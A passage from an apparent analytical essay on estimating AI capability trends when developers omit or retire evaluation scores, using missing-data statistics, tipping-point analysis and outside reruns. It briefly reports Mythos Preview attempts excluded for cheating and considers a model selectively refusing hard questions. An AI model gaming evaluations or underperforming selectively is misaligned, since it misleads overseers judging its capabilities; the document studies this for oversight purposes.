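Selection models and pattern-mixture models describe the same joint distribution, so an assumption in one implies an assumption in the other. Suppose reported scores are normally distributed around the trend with variance σ², and unreported scores have the same distribution shifted by δ. The odds that a score z is missing are proportional to the unreported density at z divided by the reported density, so the log-odds rise by δ/σ² for each one-logit increase in z. This slope is the coefficient φ₁ in Diggle and Kenward's dropout equation.

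With σ at 0.4 logits, an offset of 0.5 implies a φ₁ of about 3.1. The offset moves release 4 only from 73 to 82 per cent, but it implies that the odds of omission are almost five times as high for a score of 82 as for a score of 73. Checking an assumption both as an offset and as a value of φ₁ can therefore show that it is stronger than it looked.

Most readers will find the offset δ easier to judge than φ₁. *Development of a practical approach to expert elicitation for randomised controlled trials*, a study based on the IMPROVE trial, used a pattern-mixture model because, in the team's experience, its assumptions were more accessible to regulators and trial statisticians. A biosecurity specialist could say whether a new model might plausibly have scored 88 per cent instead of 73, but would struggle to put a value on φ₁. Even so, δ is a difference from what the trend predicts, not from the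 last published score, and Gorbach and colleagues warn that experts find such conditional differences hard to estimate.

The offset is also harder to mistake for a finding. *Evaluation of a weighting approach for performing sensitivity analysis after multiple imputation* states that analysts can't estimate δ from the data. A selection model does produce an estimate of φ₁, which readers may trust too much. Little's research page, *missing data*, lists the vulnerability of Heckman's method among his earlier findings and says that pattern-mixture models don't require the missing-data mechanism to be specified precisely. They still require the analyst to assume something about the missing scores.

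Gorbach and colleagues tested methods of both kinds on simulated datasets of 1,000 observations, in which a value's chance of being missing depended on the value itself. No method worked well in every case, but imputation with offsets was the most reliable overall, even when a selection model had generated the data. However, its best versions took their offsets from the complete simulated data, which a real analyst would never have. With wrong offsets or a wrong model, methods of this kind could do worse than discarding the incomplete cases. A method that estimated the offset from the observed data was the least stable of those that needed no values from the analyst.

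With only four scores, a pattern-mixture model has a practical advantage because the analyst sets δ by hand instead of estimating a reporting equation. Even far larger datasets can be too small to estimate one. *How much can we learn about missing data?*, a study of a psychiatric trial, could fit its model of informative missingness only after fixing some of the model's parameters.

Offsets are already used for data that resemble evaluation scores more closely than patients' records do. *Change of d-irection* recommends them for meta-analyses in psychology, where the missing item can be the result of a whole study. The other studies in the meta-analysis can help predict that result. When a retired evaluation has no close substitute, its missing scores can be predicted only from the line, so δ has to account for both the developer's reasons for not reporting them and the chance that the line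 was wrong.

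## How far the trend depends on the reason assumed

An analyst can't determine the offset δ from published scores, so they should repeat the calculation with several values of δ and report which conclusions change. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis, and drug regulators expect one when a clinical trial has missing data.

The US National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) recommends making sensitivity analysis a mandatory part of reporting a trial. An analyst can report the lowest and highest estimates over a plausible range of offsets, or look for the offsets that would overturn the conclusion reached by assuming the data are missing at random. The analyst can also average over the offsets if there is reliable prior information about them. The council found no consensus on how to turn the results into a decision, but advised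 giving little weight to analyses with extreme assumptions.

Searching for the offsets that overturn a conclusion is called a tipping point analysis. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline shared by drug regulators in several regions, gives it as an example of how to test robustness. ICH advises planning the analysis in advance and generally changing one assumption at a time, so that analysts can tell which change affected the result. The analysis also has to keep estimating the same quantity. If an analyst switches from the missing score to the capability behind it, a different answer is not evidence that the trend is fragile, because the question has changed.

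### Six reasons for the same gap

The table applies six possible reasons for the missing scores to the constructed series. It uses the slope formula for pattern-mixture models, with a separate offset for each release. The three rows on selective omission assume a scatter of 0.4 logits and use the average missing score.

| Assumed reason | δ at release 4 | δ at release 5 | Release 4 | Release 5 | Slope |
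|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff ran out of time, or a rule used earlier published scores | 0 | 0 | 73% | 83% | 0.60 |
| Developer omits scores of 80% or below three times as often as higher ones | −0.07 | −0.17 | 72% | 81% | 0.57 |
| Developer omits scores above 80% three times as often as lower ones | 0.15 | 0.12 | 76% | 85% | 0.63 |
| Developer omits every score above 80% and no others | 0.60 | 0.20 | 83% | 86% | 0.68 |
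| Developer saw 95% on both releases and called the test saturated | 1.95 | 1.35 | 95% | 95% | 0.96 |
| Only 70% of the questions are answerable | −0.15 or lower | −0.75 or lower | 70% at most | 70% at most | 0.48 at most |

The steepest slope is twice the shallowest. The first release to reach the 80 per cent threshold is release 5 in the top three rows and release 4 in the next two. Neither release can reach it if 30 per cent of the questions are unanswerable.

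Innocent reasons for dropping a test change the slope of the trend most. A developer that honestly dropped a saturated test after seeing two scores of 95 per cent leaves a larger error in the trend than one that hid every score above the threshold. Knowing whether a developer is trustworthy therefore isn't enough to decide how far to adjust its missing scores.

### Tipping points

An analyst who can't choose between these reasons can calculate how large δ must be to change each conclusion. For a single release, this requires only its predicted logit and the threshold's logit of 1.386. The line predicts a logit of 0.998 for release 4, so that release had already reached the threshold if δ is at least 1.386 − 0.998, or 0.39. The line predicts 1.596 for release 5, so that release was still below the threshold if δ is −0.21 or less.

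The table also includes two conclusions about the slope. Both assume that the two releases have the same offset, and the one about statistical significance also assumes a scatter of 0.3 logits.

| Conclusion if δ = 0 | Overturned if δ is | Release 4 would score | Release 5 would score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 5 has reached 80% | −0.21 or less | 69% | 80% |
| Release 4 has not reached 80% | 0.39 or more | 80% | 88% |
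| The upward slope is statistically significant | −1.46 or less | 39% | 53% |
| The fitted slope is upward | −2.61 or less | 17% | 27% |

The upward trend is very hard to overturn, because release 4 would have to score lower than release 0 to flatten the line. The crossing date is much easier to change, since an error of about three percentage points at release 5 is enough.

This fragility would also appear with other numbers. With a common offset, release 5 is the first to cross the threshold only if δ lies between −0.21 and 0.39, a range of 0.60 logits. The width of this range must equal the slope of the line, because raising both scores by one release's worth of progress puts release 4 where release 5 was. Anyone who names the release that first crossed a threshold is therefore assuming that δ lies within a range no wider than the usual gain from one release.

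Tipping points also depend on whether the claim is about a model or about the fitted line, so a report should state which it means. If the analyst refits the line to all six scores, an offset of 0.57 is needed for the line to reach 80 per cent as early as release 4. The refitted line lies below the imputed score for release 4 because the four earlier scores pull it down.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski proposed in 1989 to begin with no assumptions at all about the missing values. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the resulting worst-case bounds as the widest range consistent with the observed data. For the share of releases above the threshold, the calculation is

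share above 80% = (4/6) × 0 + (2/6) × q

where q is the unknown share of the two unreported releases that scored above 80. Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the answer lies between 0 and 33 per cent. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that the width of such a bound is always the proportion of missing outcomes, here one third. The range of 12 to 52 per cent for the 100 developers in the earlier example is 40 points wide for the same reason, because 40 of them published nothing. Collecting more series with the same proportion missing would not narrow it.

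Bounds on the slope have to use raw percentages, which limit each missing score to between 0 and 100. The logits of 0 and 100 are infinite, so a line fitted to logits could have any slope.

| Assumption about releases 4 and 5 | Lowest slope (points per release) | Highest slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5.1 | 17.8 |
| At least 55% | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Scores never fall, so at least 60% | 8.6 | 17.8 |

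Without assumptions, even the direction of the trend is unknown. Assuming that scores never fall settles the direction and removes more than half of the range, but it barely narrows down which release first crossed the threshold of 80. It could have been release 4, release 5 or neither. The assumption rules out only the case in which release 4 crossed the threshold and release 5 fell back below it.

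The premise that models never get worse is also doubtful between neighbouring releases, since Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 on three of Anthropic's six published research tasks. Allowing a fall of five points reduces the lowest slope only from 8.6 to 7.5, so an analyst can defend an upward trend in this series without that premise.

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very conservative. Manski's response was that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, a principle that *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) quotes from his 2003 book. On that view, the wide range here is useful because it lets readers see how much of a narrower range comes from assumptions, which is nearly all of it when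 a third of the scores are missing, including the two that matter most.

### From an offset to the developer's behaviour

An analyst can more easily judge whether an offset of 0.39 is plausible by working out how strongly the developer would have to favour omitting high scores to produce it.

Let b be the rise in the log-odds of omission for each extra logit of score. The comparison with selection models put this rise at δ/σ² for normally distributed scores, which rearranges to

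δ = bσ²

Starting from the developer's behaviour gives the same result. By Bayes' theorem, the distribution of omitted scores is the distribution of reported scores multiplied by a factor that grows with the score:

f(z | omitted) ∝ f(z | reported) × e^(bz)

*Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) derives the same link for prediction models when outcomes are known in one population but not another. *Modeling Multivariate Missingness with Tree Graphs and Conjugate Odds* (2026) explains that multiplying a distribution by such a factor shifts its "natural parameter" by a fixed amount. For a normal distribution with known variance σ², that parameter is the mean divided by σ², so adding b to it raises the mean by bσ².

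The variance matters because a developer can only select among scores that differ. If every model's score fell exactly on the line, δ would be zero however strongly the developer preferred to hide high scores. The table shows how strong that preference must be to produce an offset of 0.39 at release 4. Its last column assumes that the developer omits a score of 60 per cent one time in ten.

| Scatter σ (logits) | Odds of omission rise, per logit, by a factor of | Chance of omitting a score of 80% |
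|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75 | 88% |
| 0.4 | 11 | 55% |
| 0.63 | 2.6 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 17% |

If σ, the scatter in scores, is 0.4 logits, the developer has to omit most scores of 80 per cent but only a tenth of scores of 60 per cent. That is close to a policy of concealment, and the documented retirements give no evidence of one. If σ is 0.8, the developer needs only a mild reluctance to publish high scores, which is plausible for almost any company. But the four reported scores lie within about 0.01 logits of a straight line, which is hard to reconcile with a scatter of 0.8.

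The row for 0.63 is probably the fairest guide. A scatter of 0.4 describes how far scores fall from a known line, but the analyst has estimated the line from four scores and extended it by one release. This multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/4 + 2.5²/5, or 2.5, so the standard deviation of the forecast rises to 0.63 and the required factor falls from 11 to 2.6. With that factor, a company might publish a score of 60 per cent nine times in ten and a score of 80 nearly eight times in ten, which would be unremarkable. An offset of 0.39 is therefore believable for a developer with some wish to look safe, though it would still be strange to assume it without any sign of that wish. Even if δ were zero, the wider forecast would give release 4 a 27 per cent chance of exceeding 80.

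An analyst can also judge b by comparing it with something observable. *Handling Nonmonotone Missing Data with Available Complete-Case Missing Value Assumption* (2022) expresses the assumed effect of an unobserved variable as a fraction of the estimated effect of an observed one. With records of many tests, an analyst could estimate how strongly a model's last published score predicts that the developer will drop the test, then ask whether the unobserved new score could plausibly matter more. One developer's series is too little data for this because it contains only one decision to drop the test.

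The formula also assumes that the log-odds of omission rise steadily with the score. If a developer hides both very high and very low scores, the normal example in *Flexible sensitivity analysis for observational studies without observable implications* (2018) fits better. In that example, the log-odds can follow a curve, and the omitted scores can differ from the reported ones in spread as well as average, so an offset alone can't describe them.

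For right-or-wrong answers, the same work shows that the shift in log-odds is b itself, with no variance involved. This gives a tipping point for a real result. GPT-6 Astra answered 38 of OpenAI's 60 tacit knowledge questions correctly, got six wrong and refused 16. It needed 48 correct answers to reach the 80 per cent threshold, so it would have had to get at least ten of the 16 right. Its odds of a correct answer were 38 to 6 on the questions it answered, which is 3.8 times the odds of 10 to 6 for getting ten of the 16 right. Astra was therefore below the threshold only if its odds of refusing were more than about 3.8 times as high on questions it would have got wrong as on questions it would have got right. That is a large difference, but possible if it refused the hardest questions.

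### Hiding known scores

An analyst can get some evidence of how large offsets tend to be by hiding a published score from a past release, predicting it from earlier scores and comparing the prediction with the actual score. The Claude Mythos Preview card allows this for six automated research tasks because it lists scores for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

With only two earlier scores, the prediction repeats the change between them. For example, the training speed-up rose from 16.53 to 34 times, a factor of 2.06. Repeating that factor predicts about 70 times for Mythos Preview, which achieved 51.91. The table shows the same calculation for every task, using logarithms for the top four and logits for the two scores that look like proportions. A positive offset means that Mythos Preview did better than predicted.

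| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Predicted | Mythos Preview | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model training (speed-up) | 16.53 | 34 | 70 | 51.91 | −0.30 (log) |
| Kernel, a piece of low-level code (speed-up) | 252.42 | 190 | 143 | 399.42 | 1.03 (log) |
| Time series forecasting (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 5.89 | 4.55 | 0.26 (log) |
| Quadruped reinforcement learning (score) | 19.48 | 20.96 | 22.6 | 30.87 | 0.31 (log) |
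| Compiler (pass rate) | 69.37% | 65.83% | 62.1% | 77.2% | 0.73 (logit) |
| Internal suite 2 (score) | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.620 | 0.65 | 0.13 (logit) |

Mythos Preview beat the prediction on five of the six tasks. Anthropic describes it as a larger jump in capability than most of its releases, so the offsets are probably higher than a typical release would produce. They may still suit the purpose, because tests tend to become saturated and disappear when capability jumps this much.

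However, a line through two points gives very unreliable predictions. The prediction is twice the later score minus the earlier one, so chance errors in the later score count double. If each score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the predicted and observed scores has a standard deviation of √6 × σ, or about 2.4σ. With σ at 0.3 logits, that is 0.73 logits, the same size as the surprise on the compiler task, so noise could explain the surprise without any acceleration.

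On the kernel task, the result depends heavily on the middle score, from Opus 4.6. Replacing its 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold by its 427-fold speed-up with the experimental one raises the predicted speed-up for Mythos Preview from 143-fold to about 722-fold and changes the offset from 1.03 to −0.59. The standard scaffold is the right comparison because Mythos Preview used it too, but a reader who took each model's best figure would conclude that progress had slowed.

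Anthropic also revised some of the inputs. It found a bug that had limited models to a shorter context than they could handle, and reran Opus 4.6 to correct its scores. It also excluded Mythos Preview's attempts with validation problems such as cheating. Both steps are sensible, but each changes only one model's score, and a forecast based on two scores magnifies any error in the second.

The logarithmic and logit offsets shouldn't be averaged, or compared directly with δ. An offset of 1 multiplies a speed-up by 2.7 on the logarithmic scale and the odds of success by 2.7 on the logit scale. Even on one task, equal steps on the logarithmic scale don't represent equal steps in difficulty. Anthropic equates a 4-fold kernel speed-up with one hour of expert work, 200-fold with eight hours and 300-fold with 40 hours. Going from one hour to eight is therefore a step of 3.9 on the logarithmic scale,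 while going from eight to 40 is a step of 0.4.

Two other series use proportions, so their offsets are on the same scale as δ. In Anthropic's trials of a protocol for recovering a virus, biologists made an average of 5.6 critical errors out of 18 with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Extending the trend from the first two models predicts 7.7 errors for the third, so Mythos Preview was 0.86 logits more helpful than predicted. The groups had only 10 to 12 people each, and those using Opus 4.5 had four days, while the others had three.

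OpenAI's DNA design test is especially useful because OpenAI has since retired it. A line through the scores of GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol predicts 14.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 11.27 per cent. That is 0.28 logits below the prediction, while sampling error alone would produce differences of about 0.23 logits in a forecast like this.

Together with the compiler and the internal suite, these series give offsets from −0.28 to 0.86. Predictions from four scores are more accurate than predictions from two or three, so the constructed series should have smaller errors. If noise caused all the misses, scaling them down accordingly gives a range of −0.24 to 0.56. That range still includes −0.21 and 0.39, so the offsets from real models don't show which release crossed the threshold in the example. They do make an offset of −2.61, which would flatten the trend, look implausible.

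All these scores come from tests whose results the developer published, and the offsets on omitted tests could be quite different. A better check would repeat the exercise at every past release. Anthropic did something similar for its capability index. It refitted the index at each release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out.

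### A published range

Evaluations of language models rarely include ranges of this kind, but *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) reports one. The benchmark tests whether models act on what they know about their own weaknesses. Its main measure is the confident failure rate, the share of tasks in its weak subjects that a model attempts alone and gets wrong. Wang compared models working without help to models under an external system that takes away tasks in their weak subjects.

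About 28 per cent of the task components in this experiment had no result because requests to the models failed. The estimated reduction in confident failures depends heavily on how the analysis treats these missing results.

| Treatment of missing results | Reduction in confident failures |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 72.9% |
| Weight the observed results by their chance of being observed | 72.9% |
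| Count them as wrong answers | 55.5% |
| Allow a moderate dependence on the unseen results | 12.3% to 77.8% |

The top two figures agree, but this is only weakly reassuring because neither method allows for failures that depend on the unseen answers. The weights can correct only for differences that Wang could observe, such as the model or the subject. Wang's tests found that the results were not missing completely at random.

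Wang calls the treatment of missing results as wrong answers "conservative", but the range in the last row extends much lower. Counting missing answers as wrong in both conditions can miss the worst case, because part of the effect cancels out in the comparison. The reduction is smallest when the missing results favour the unaided models and count against the external system. The last row assumes only a moderate dependence, so stronger assumptions could widen the range further.

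The external system reduces failures across the whole range, so the direction of the result holds. The size of the reduction is uncertain, however, and a reduction of 12 per cent might not justify sending so many tasks elsewhere. The constructed series likewise establishes the direction of the trend but not its size, and a larger share of its data is missing.

### Continuity with earlier models

People who judge whether a model is dangerous often narrow the range of plausible capabilities by assuming that the model resembles its predecessors. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, broadly agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.5 was below the capability thresholds he considered. But he wrote that he would have been much less sure from the system card alone, because most of the autonomy and cyber tests were saturated. His agreement depended a lot on evidence from outside the card, on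 assuming some continuity with earlier models, and on Opus 4.5 not being a big scale-up from them.

Consecutive models often share much of their design and training, so it is reasonable to start by assuming a modest change, and Greenblatt was unusually open about doing so. In the notation used here, this assumption of continuity means that δ is close to zero. The trend depends most on this assumption when tests are saturated or missing, because few scores are left that could show it to be wrong.

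The argument from continuity can easily become circular. An analyst might fill in the missing scores by assuming continuity, then cite the smooth trend as evidence that the new model is no great leap, when the smoothness came from the assumption. Greenblatt's version is better because it includes a condition that someone could check, the size of the scale-up. Outsiders usually can't check it, since developers publish little about how much computing power or training went into each model.

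The assumption also failed within two releases of Opus 4.5, when Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend. Greenblatt's judgement of Opus 4.5 may still have been right, but a reader who applied the same assumption to Mythos Preview would have underestimated its gains. The small and mixed changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the research tasks would not have helped the reader foresee them.

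How much continuity an analyst must assume depends on the conclusion. Suppose continuity means only that a release makes between zero and twice the usual progress. In the constructed series, δ then lies between −0.60 and 0.60. Release 4 could have scored anywhere from 60 to 83 per cent and release 5 from 73 to 90, so either could be on either side of the threshold. To conclude that release 5 crossed first, the analyst has to assume that both models were within about 0.2 logits of the trend line, or roughly four percentage points at release 4 and three at release 5. That is more precise than what most people mean when they call a model "continuous" with its predecessors.

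## Outside scores and reporting rules that narrow the range

An analyst has to assume a value for δ only when nobody has measured the missing score or anything close to it. Outside evaluators run some of the same tests as developers, and someone could rerun a retired test on a newer model. Either result can replace the assumed value if it comes from nearly the same test, model and conditions.

### The same test in other hands

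SecureBio ran its virology test on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra and got 57.8 per cent, while OpenAI got 55.78 per cent. Excluding refusals, as SecureBio prefers, raises OpenAI's score to about 60.2 per cent, 2.4 points above SecureBio's. The two may also have tested different checkpoints, and SecureBio ran its test with OpenAI's production safeguard classifiers switched off.

Even so, 2.4 points is only 0.10 logits here. In the constructed series, the offset at release 4 could be anywhere from below −0.15 to 1.95, depending on the reason for the gap. An outside score with an error of 0.10 would rule out most of that range.

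A different answer format can cause much larger errors. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe how OpenAI tested o3, an earlier model, on a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59 per cent. When SecureBio later ran both models on its recommended version, in which they must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

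If OpenAI had published only o1's score and an analyst had taken o3's from SecureBio, the series would have fallen from 59 to 44 per cent, even though o3 was the better model. A single correction wouldn't have fixed this, because SecureBio's score was 0.98 logits below OpenAI's for o1 and 0.61 below for o3.

Scores also depend on the tools and computing budget used in testing. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, kept running it, so its scores carry over any faults in the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 81.0 per cent for GPT-5.5, 87.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.6 for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI warns that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in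 prompts, scaffolding and token budgets. An analyst should therefore treat CAISI's scores as a separate series instead of adding them to a developer's.

Readers often can't check whether two evaluators used the same settings. In the data behind *Evaluation Cards*, 95.6 per cent of results don't state the limit on the length of a model's output, and no result from an agentic test states the limits on the run. *Evaluation Cards* also compares 180 model-benchmark pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported. For these pairs, developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while outsiders gave 16.6 per cent of them.

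An evaluator without special access has to use the public service, which may block answers without notice. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, found that silent filtering by providers ranged from 0 to 78.6 per cent across 12 models. If a filter removed a fifth of a model's correct answers, a true score of 80 per cent would be measured as 64 per cent, an error of 0.81 logits. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that limits on the number of requests can leave evaluators with too little data. Evaluators with early access may instead have too little time. Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

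Outside evaluators also drop old tests. CAISI now lists Cybench and CVE-Bench as "historical" benchmarks. It still uses their old results in its capability estimates, but its July score table includes neither benchmark. Outside scores can therefore stop at about the same time as the developer's.

Some outside evaluators continue to score models on their own tests. For example, AISI, the British institute, runs models from several developers on its cyber ranges. These scores can't replace the missing ones on OpenAI's cyber range because the ranges are different. AISI also treats its range results as weaker evidence than results from its narrower cyber tasks, because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

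Outside results can also show how much a developer's choice of tests matters. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance. V4 looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but scored 199 points lower on CAISI's set, where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. That gap is about 1.1 logits. In the constructed series, an offset of 0.39 logits would be enough to move the threshold crossing to release 4. DeepSeek may not have hidden anything, though, because CAISI's set included tests that models were unlikely to have seen in training, which could explain part of the gap.

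### Rerunning a sample of dropped tests

Survey researchers have a similar problem when people don't reply. One remedy is to make a special effort to reach a random sample of those people. An outside body could likewise rerun a random sample of dropped evaluations on newer models.

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 developers published no score for their next model. Without further information, the share of all models scoring above 80 per cent could be from 12 to 52 per cent. Suppose an evaluator picks 20 of the 40 unreported models at random and reruns the test, and eight score above 80 per cent. The best estimate is then that 16 of the 40 are above the threshold, or 28 of all 100. The 95 per cent interval for the overall share is about 22 to 34 per cent.

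The evaluator doesn't need to know why the scores were missing, but it has to choose which models to test at random. If developers could volunteer their models, those with low scores might come forward first. The evaluator could then test 20 models, find none above the threshold and wrongly conclude that the other 20 were also below it.

A single recovered score is already useful for the constructed series. Suppose an evaluator reruns the old test on release 4 under the old conditions and gets 76 per cent. That is 1.153 logits and the line predicted 0.998, so δ at release 4 is 0.155. The result also rules out three of the six reasons considered earlier:

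- The developer can't have a rule of omitting only scores above 80 per cent.
- It can't have seen 95 per cent on this release and called the test saturated.
- More than 70 per cent of the questions must be answerable.

The remaining reasons imply slopes between 0.59 and 0.63 logits per release once the analyst includes the recovered score. Before the rerun, the slope could have been anything from below 0.48 to 0.96.

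Release 5's score is still missing, but it becomes easier to predict. A line through all five known scores predicts 85 per cent. If scores scatter around the line by 0.4 logits, the standard deviation of the forecast falls from 0.77 to 0.58 logits, because the line is now fitted to one more score and extended by one release instead of two. The chance that release 5 scores above the threshold rises from 61 to 72 per cent.

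An evaluator who can rerun the test on only one release might do better to choose release 5. If scores never fall from one release to the next and release 5 scores below 80 per cent, then release 4 is below 80 too, and neither has crossed the threshold. Under the original forecast, the chance that release 5 scores below 80 is 39 per cent. Testing release 4 settles which release crossed first only if it scores above 80, which has a 27 per cent chance.

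Cost is a serious objection to running human trials but a weaker one to running question sets. Evaluators can also run only part of a test. CAISI used item response theory to estimate DeepSeek V4's score on a set of 285 hacking challenges from a subset of them. If a model's true score is about 75 per cent, testing it on 100 random questions gives a standard error of about four percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish 75 per cent from 95, but not to tell whether the true score is above or below 80.

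Contamination is harder to deal with, because a newer model may have learned the answers in training, which would inflate its score on a rerun. The error would probably grow with each release. Unpublished tests are safer, so OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, which has never been published and which OpenAI may soon retire, would be a good candidate for reruns.

A developer may also have withdrawn or changed the model. OpenAI notes that the scores it lists for earlier models may come from later versions of those models. A rerun on an updated model doesn't recover the original score. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need stable access to models even after newer ones replace them. Open-weight models largely avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy. For example, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 on its own cloud servers from downloaded weights.

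### Shadow variables

When nobody can rerun the test, an outside result on a related test may still help. It can serve as a shadow variable, which is related to the missing score but, once that score is known, gives no further information about whether the developer reported it. By contrast, the report format in the earlier selection example affected whether a score appeared but not what the score was.

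Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, write the condition as

F ⊥ R | Y, X

F is the shadow variable and X is any other information the analyst has about the models. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", so F and R must be unrelated among models with the same Y and X.

Suppose an outside evaluator tests all 100 models in the earlier example on its own benchmark and rates each one high or low.

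| Developer's score | Models | Rated high by the evaluator | Rated low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, below 60% | 24 | 3 | 21 |
| Published, 60 to 80% | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Published, above 80% | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Unpublished | 40 | 18 | 22 |

The evaluator gave a high rating to a quarter of the models with published scores of 80 per cent or less, and to three quarters of those above 80. Suppose the same rates hold for the 40 models whose scores were not published. If none of them were above 80, the evaluator would have rated about ten high, but it rated 18 high. Each model above 80 adds an average of 0.5 to the number of high ratings, so 16 of the 40 would need to be above 80 to account for the other eight. With the 12 published models above 80, that makes 28 of the full 100.

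This calculation treats all scores of 80 per cent or less alike. If developers omit a score of 75 more often than a score of 40, a quarter is the wrong rate for the unpublished models. An analyst can allow for this by keeping the three score groups separate. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the number of omitted scores for each published one in the three groups, from lowest to highest. The table then gives two equations, one for the models rated high and one for those rated low:

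3w₁ + 9w₂ + 9w₃ = 18

21w₁ + 15w₂ + 3w₃ = 22

Because none of the three unknowns can be negative, the two equations limit their values, though they can't determine them exactly. The share of all models above 80 per cent must lie between 20 and 33 per cent. Without the evaluator's ratings, the range is 12 to 52 per cent, about three times as wide.

Classical methods require the shadow variable to be informative enough to give a single answer. Chen and colleagues use the term "weak" shadow variable for one that need not meet this requirement, and they use linear programming to find the highest and lowest possible answers. They tested the method on partly simulated data from customer-service conversations, where a language model's assessment of each conversation stood in for the customer's missing rating. The ranges were about 89 per cent narrower than without the assessments. Several shadow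 variables can be combined, and if they all satisfy the condition, adding one never widens the range.

Published data can't show whether the condition holds, so Chen and colleagues also calculate the range when it is slightly violated. If, within each score group, the odds of omission for models with either rating can differ from the group's overall odds by a factor of up to 1.2, the range in the example widens from 20–33 per cent to 12–35 per cent. The lower end is then no higher than it was without the evaluator's ratings.

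### Does an outside evaluator's result qualify?

SecureBio's results for Astra probably wouldn't qualify. OpenAI published them in its own system card, so it knew them before the card was finished. A developer that sees an alarming outside result might withhold its own score because of it, even if that score is only moderate. The outside result would then affect reporting directly, which would violate the condition.

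CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 comes closer. CAISI tested weights that DeepSeek had already released, so its results can't have influenced what DeepSeek reported at release, and DeepSeek couldn't have stopped the evaluation by refusing access. CAISI is less independent when it tests closed models, because the versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 it tested had some safeguards disabled and aren't available to the public.

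Good timing isn't enough, however. If a developer reports less once a model passes a general capability threshold, an outside test that also measures capability would help predict the omission, even among models with the same score on the omitted evaluation. Chen and colleagues describe a related trade-off, in which adding information that helps F predict the missing value can also help it predict who responds.

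The evaluator also has to test every model, including those whose developers publish nothing. If developers give less access to models they are worried about, the shadow variable will also have missing values. The method needs many models to estimate the rates in the table, so for a single series of six releases, rerunning one test would be far more informative.

### What developers could report

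Developers could provide most of this information themselves. In the constructed series, a final score at retirement, like the ones OpenAI gave for two biology tests, has the same effect as recovering release 4's score. A dated reason for dropping a test shows whether the developer decided before or after seeing the new result, which lets readers choose between the possible offsets.

A list of tests that the developer ran but did not report would remove a different uncertainty, whether a missing score was withheld or the test was never run. In the earlier example based on Dye's model, developers with scores above about 73 per cent could withhold them because readers couldn't tell these developers from those that had never run the test. With a complete list, readers would expect 70 per cent, the average, from a developer that hadn't run the test. They would assume the worst possible score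 for one that had run it and not published the result, so that developer would do better to publish.

Existing standards cover little of this. None of the 28 criteria in STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers which tests a developer ran and left out. But several would help with gaps indirectly. One covers how the developer chose the questions if it ran only part of a test, another covers the exact version of the model it tested, and a third covers predictions of near-future performance. If release 3's card had predicted 75 per cent for release 4, readers would have a forecast that people who knew the training plans had made before they had a score to hide.

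STREAM also asks developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusions and whether they registered this in advance. If a developer names a test in such a statement and later drops it, readers will notice.

*Evaluation Cards* comes closer to providing a place for a reason, with an optional field for marking a benchmark as deprecated or superseded. But none of the 635 benchmarks in its data has an entry in that field or in the one for a preregistration link.

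Reed and colleagues compared the spring 2025 reports for o3, Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, and at least one fully met eight. Individual evaluations met fewer. The best-documented evaluation in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude 4 and five of 19 for Gemini.

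None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. For example, they gave no sample questions, no full account of how the developer had drawn out the model's abilities and no concrete conditions that would have overturned their conclusions. The reports predate STREAM, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

Rules on outside access could also help. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models, information and time, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. They propose three levels of access, from querying the model with minimal information to full access to its internals. Information matters as much as model access for filling gaps in a trend, because evaluators who see a developer's internal results can tell which tests it ran.

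Access alone doesn't oblige anyone to tell the public about an omitted test. A duty to publish the results behind a safety decision wouldn't either, because a developer that has dropped a test no longer relies on it. A rule aimed at these gaps would have to require developers to say what happened to each test in the previous system card.

### Reasons for not disclosing everything

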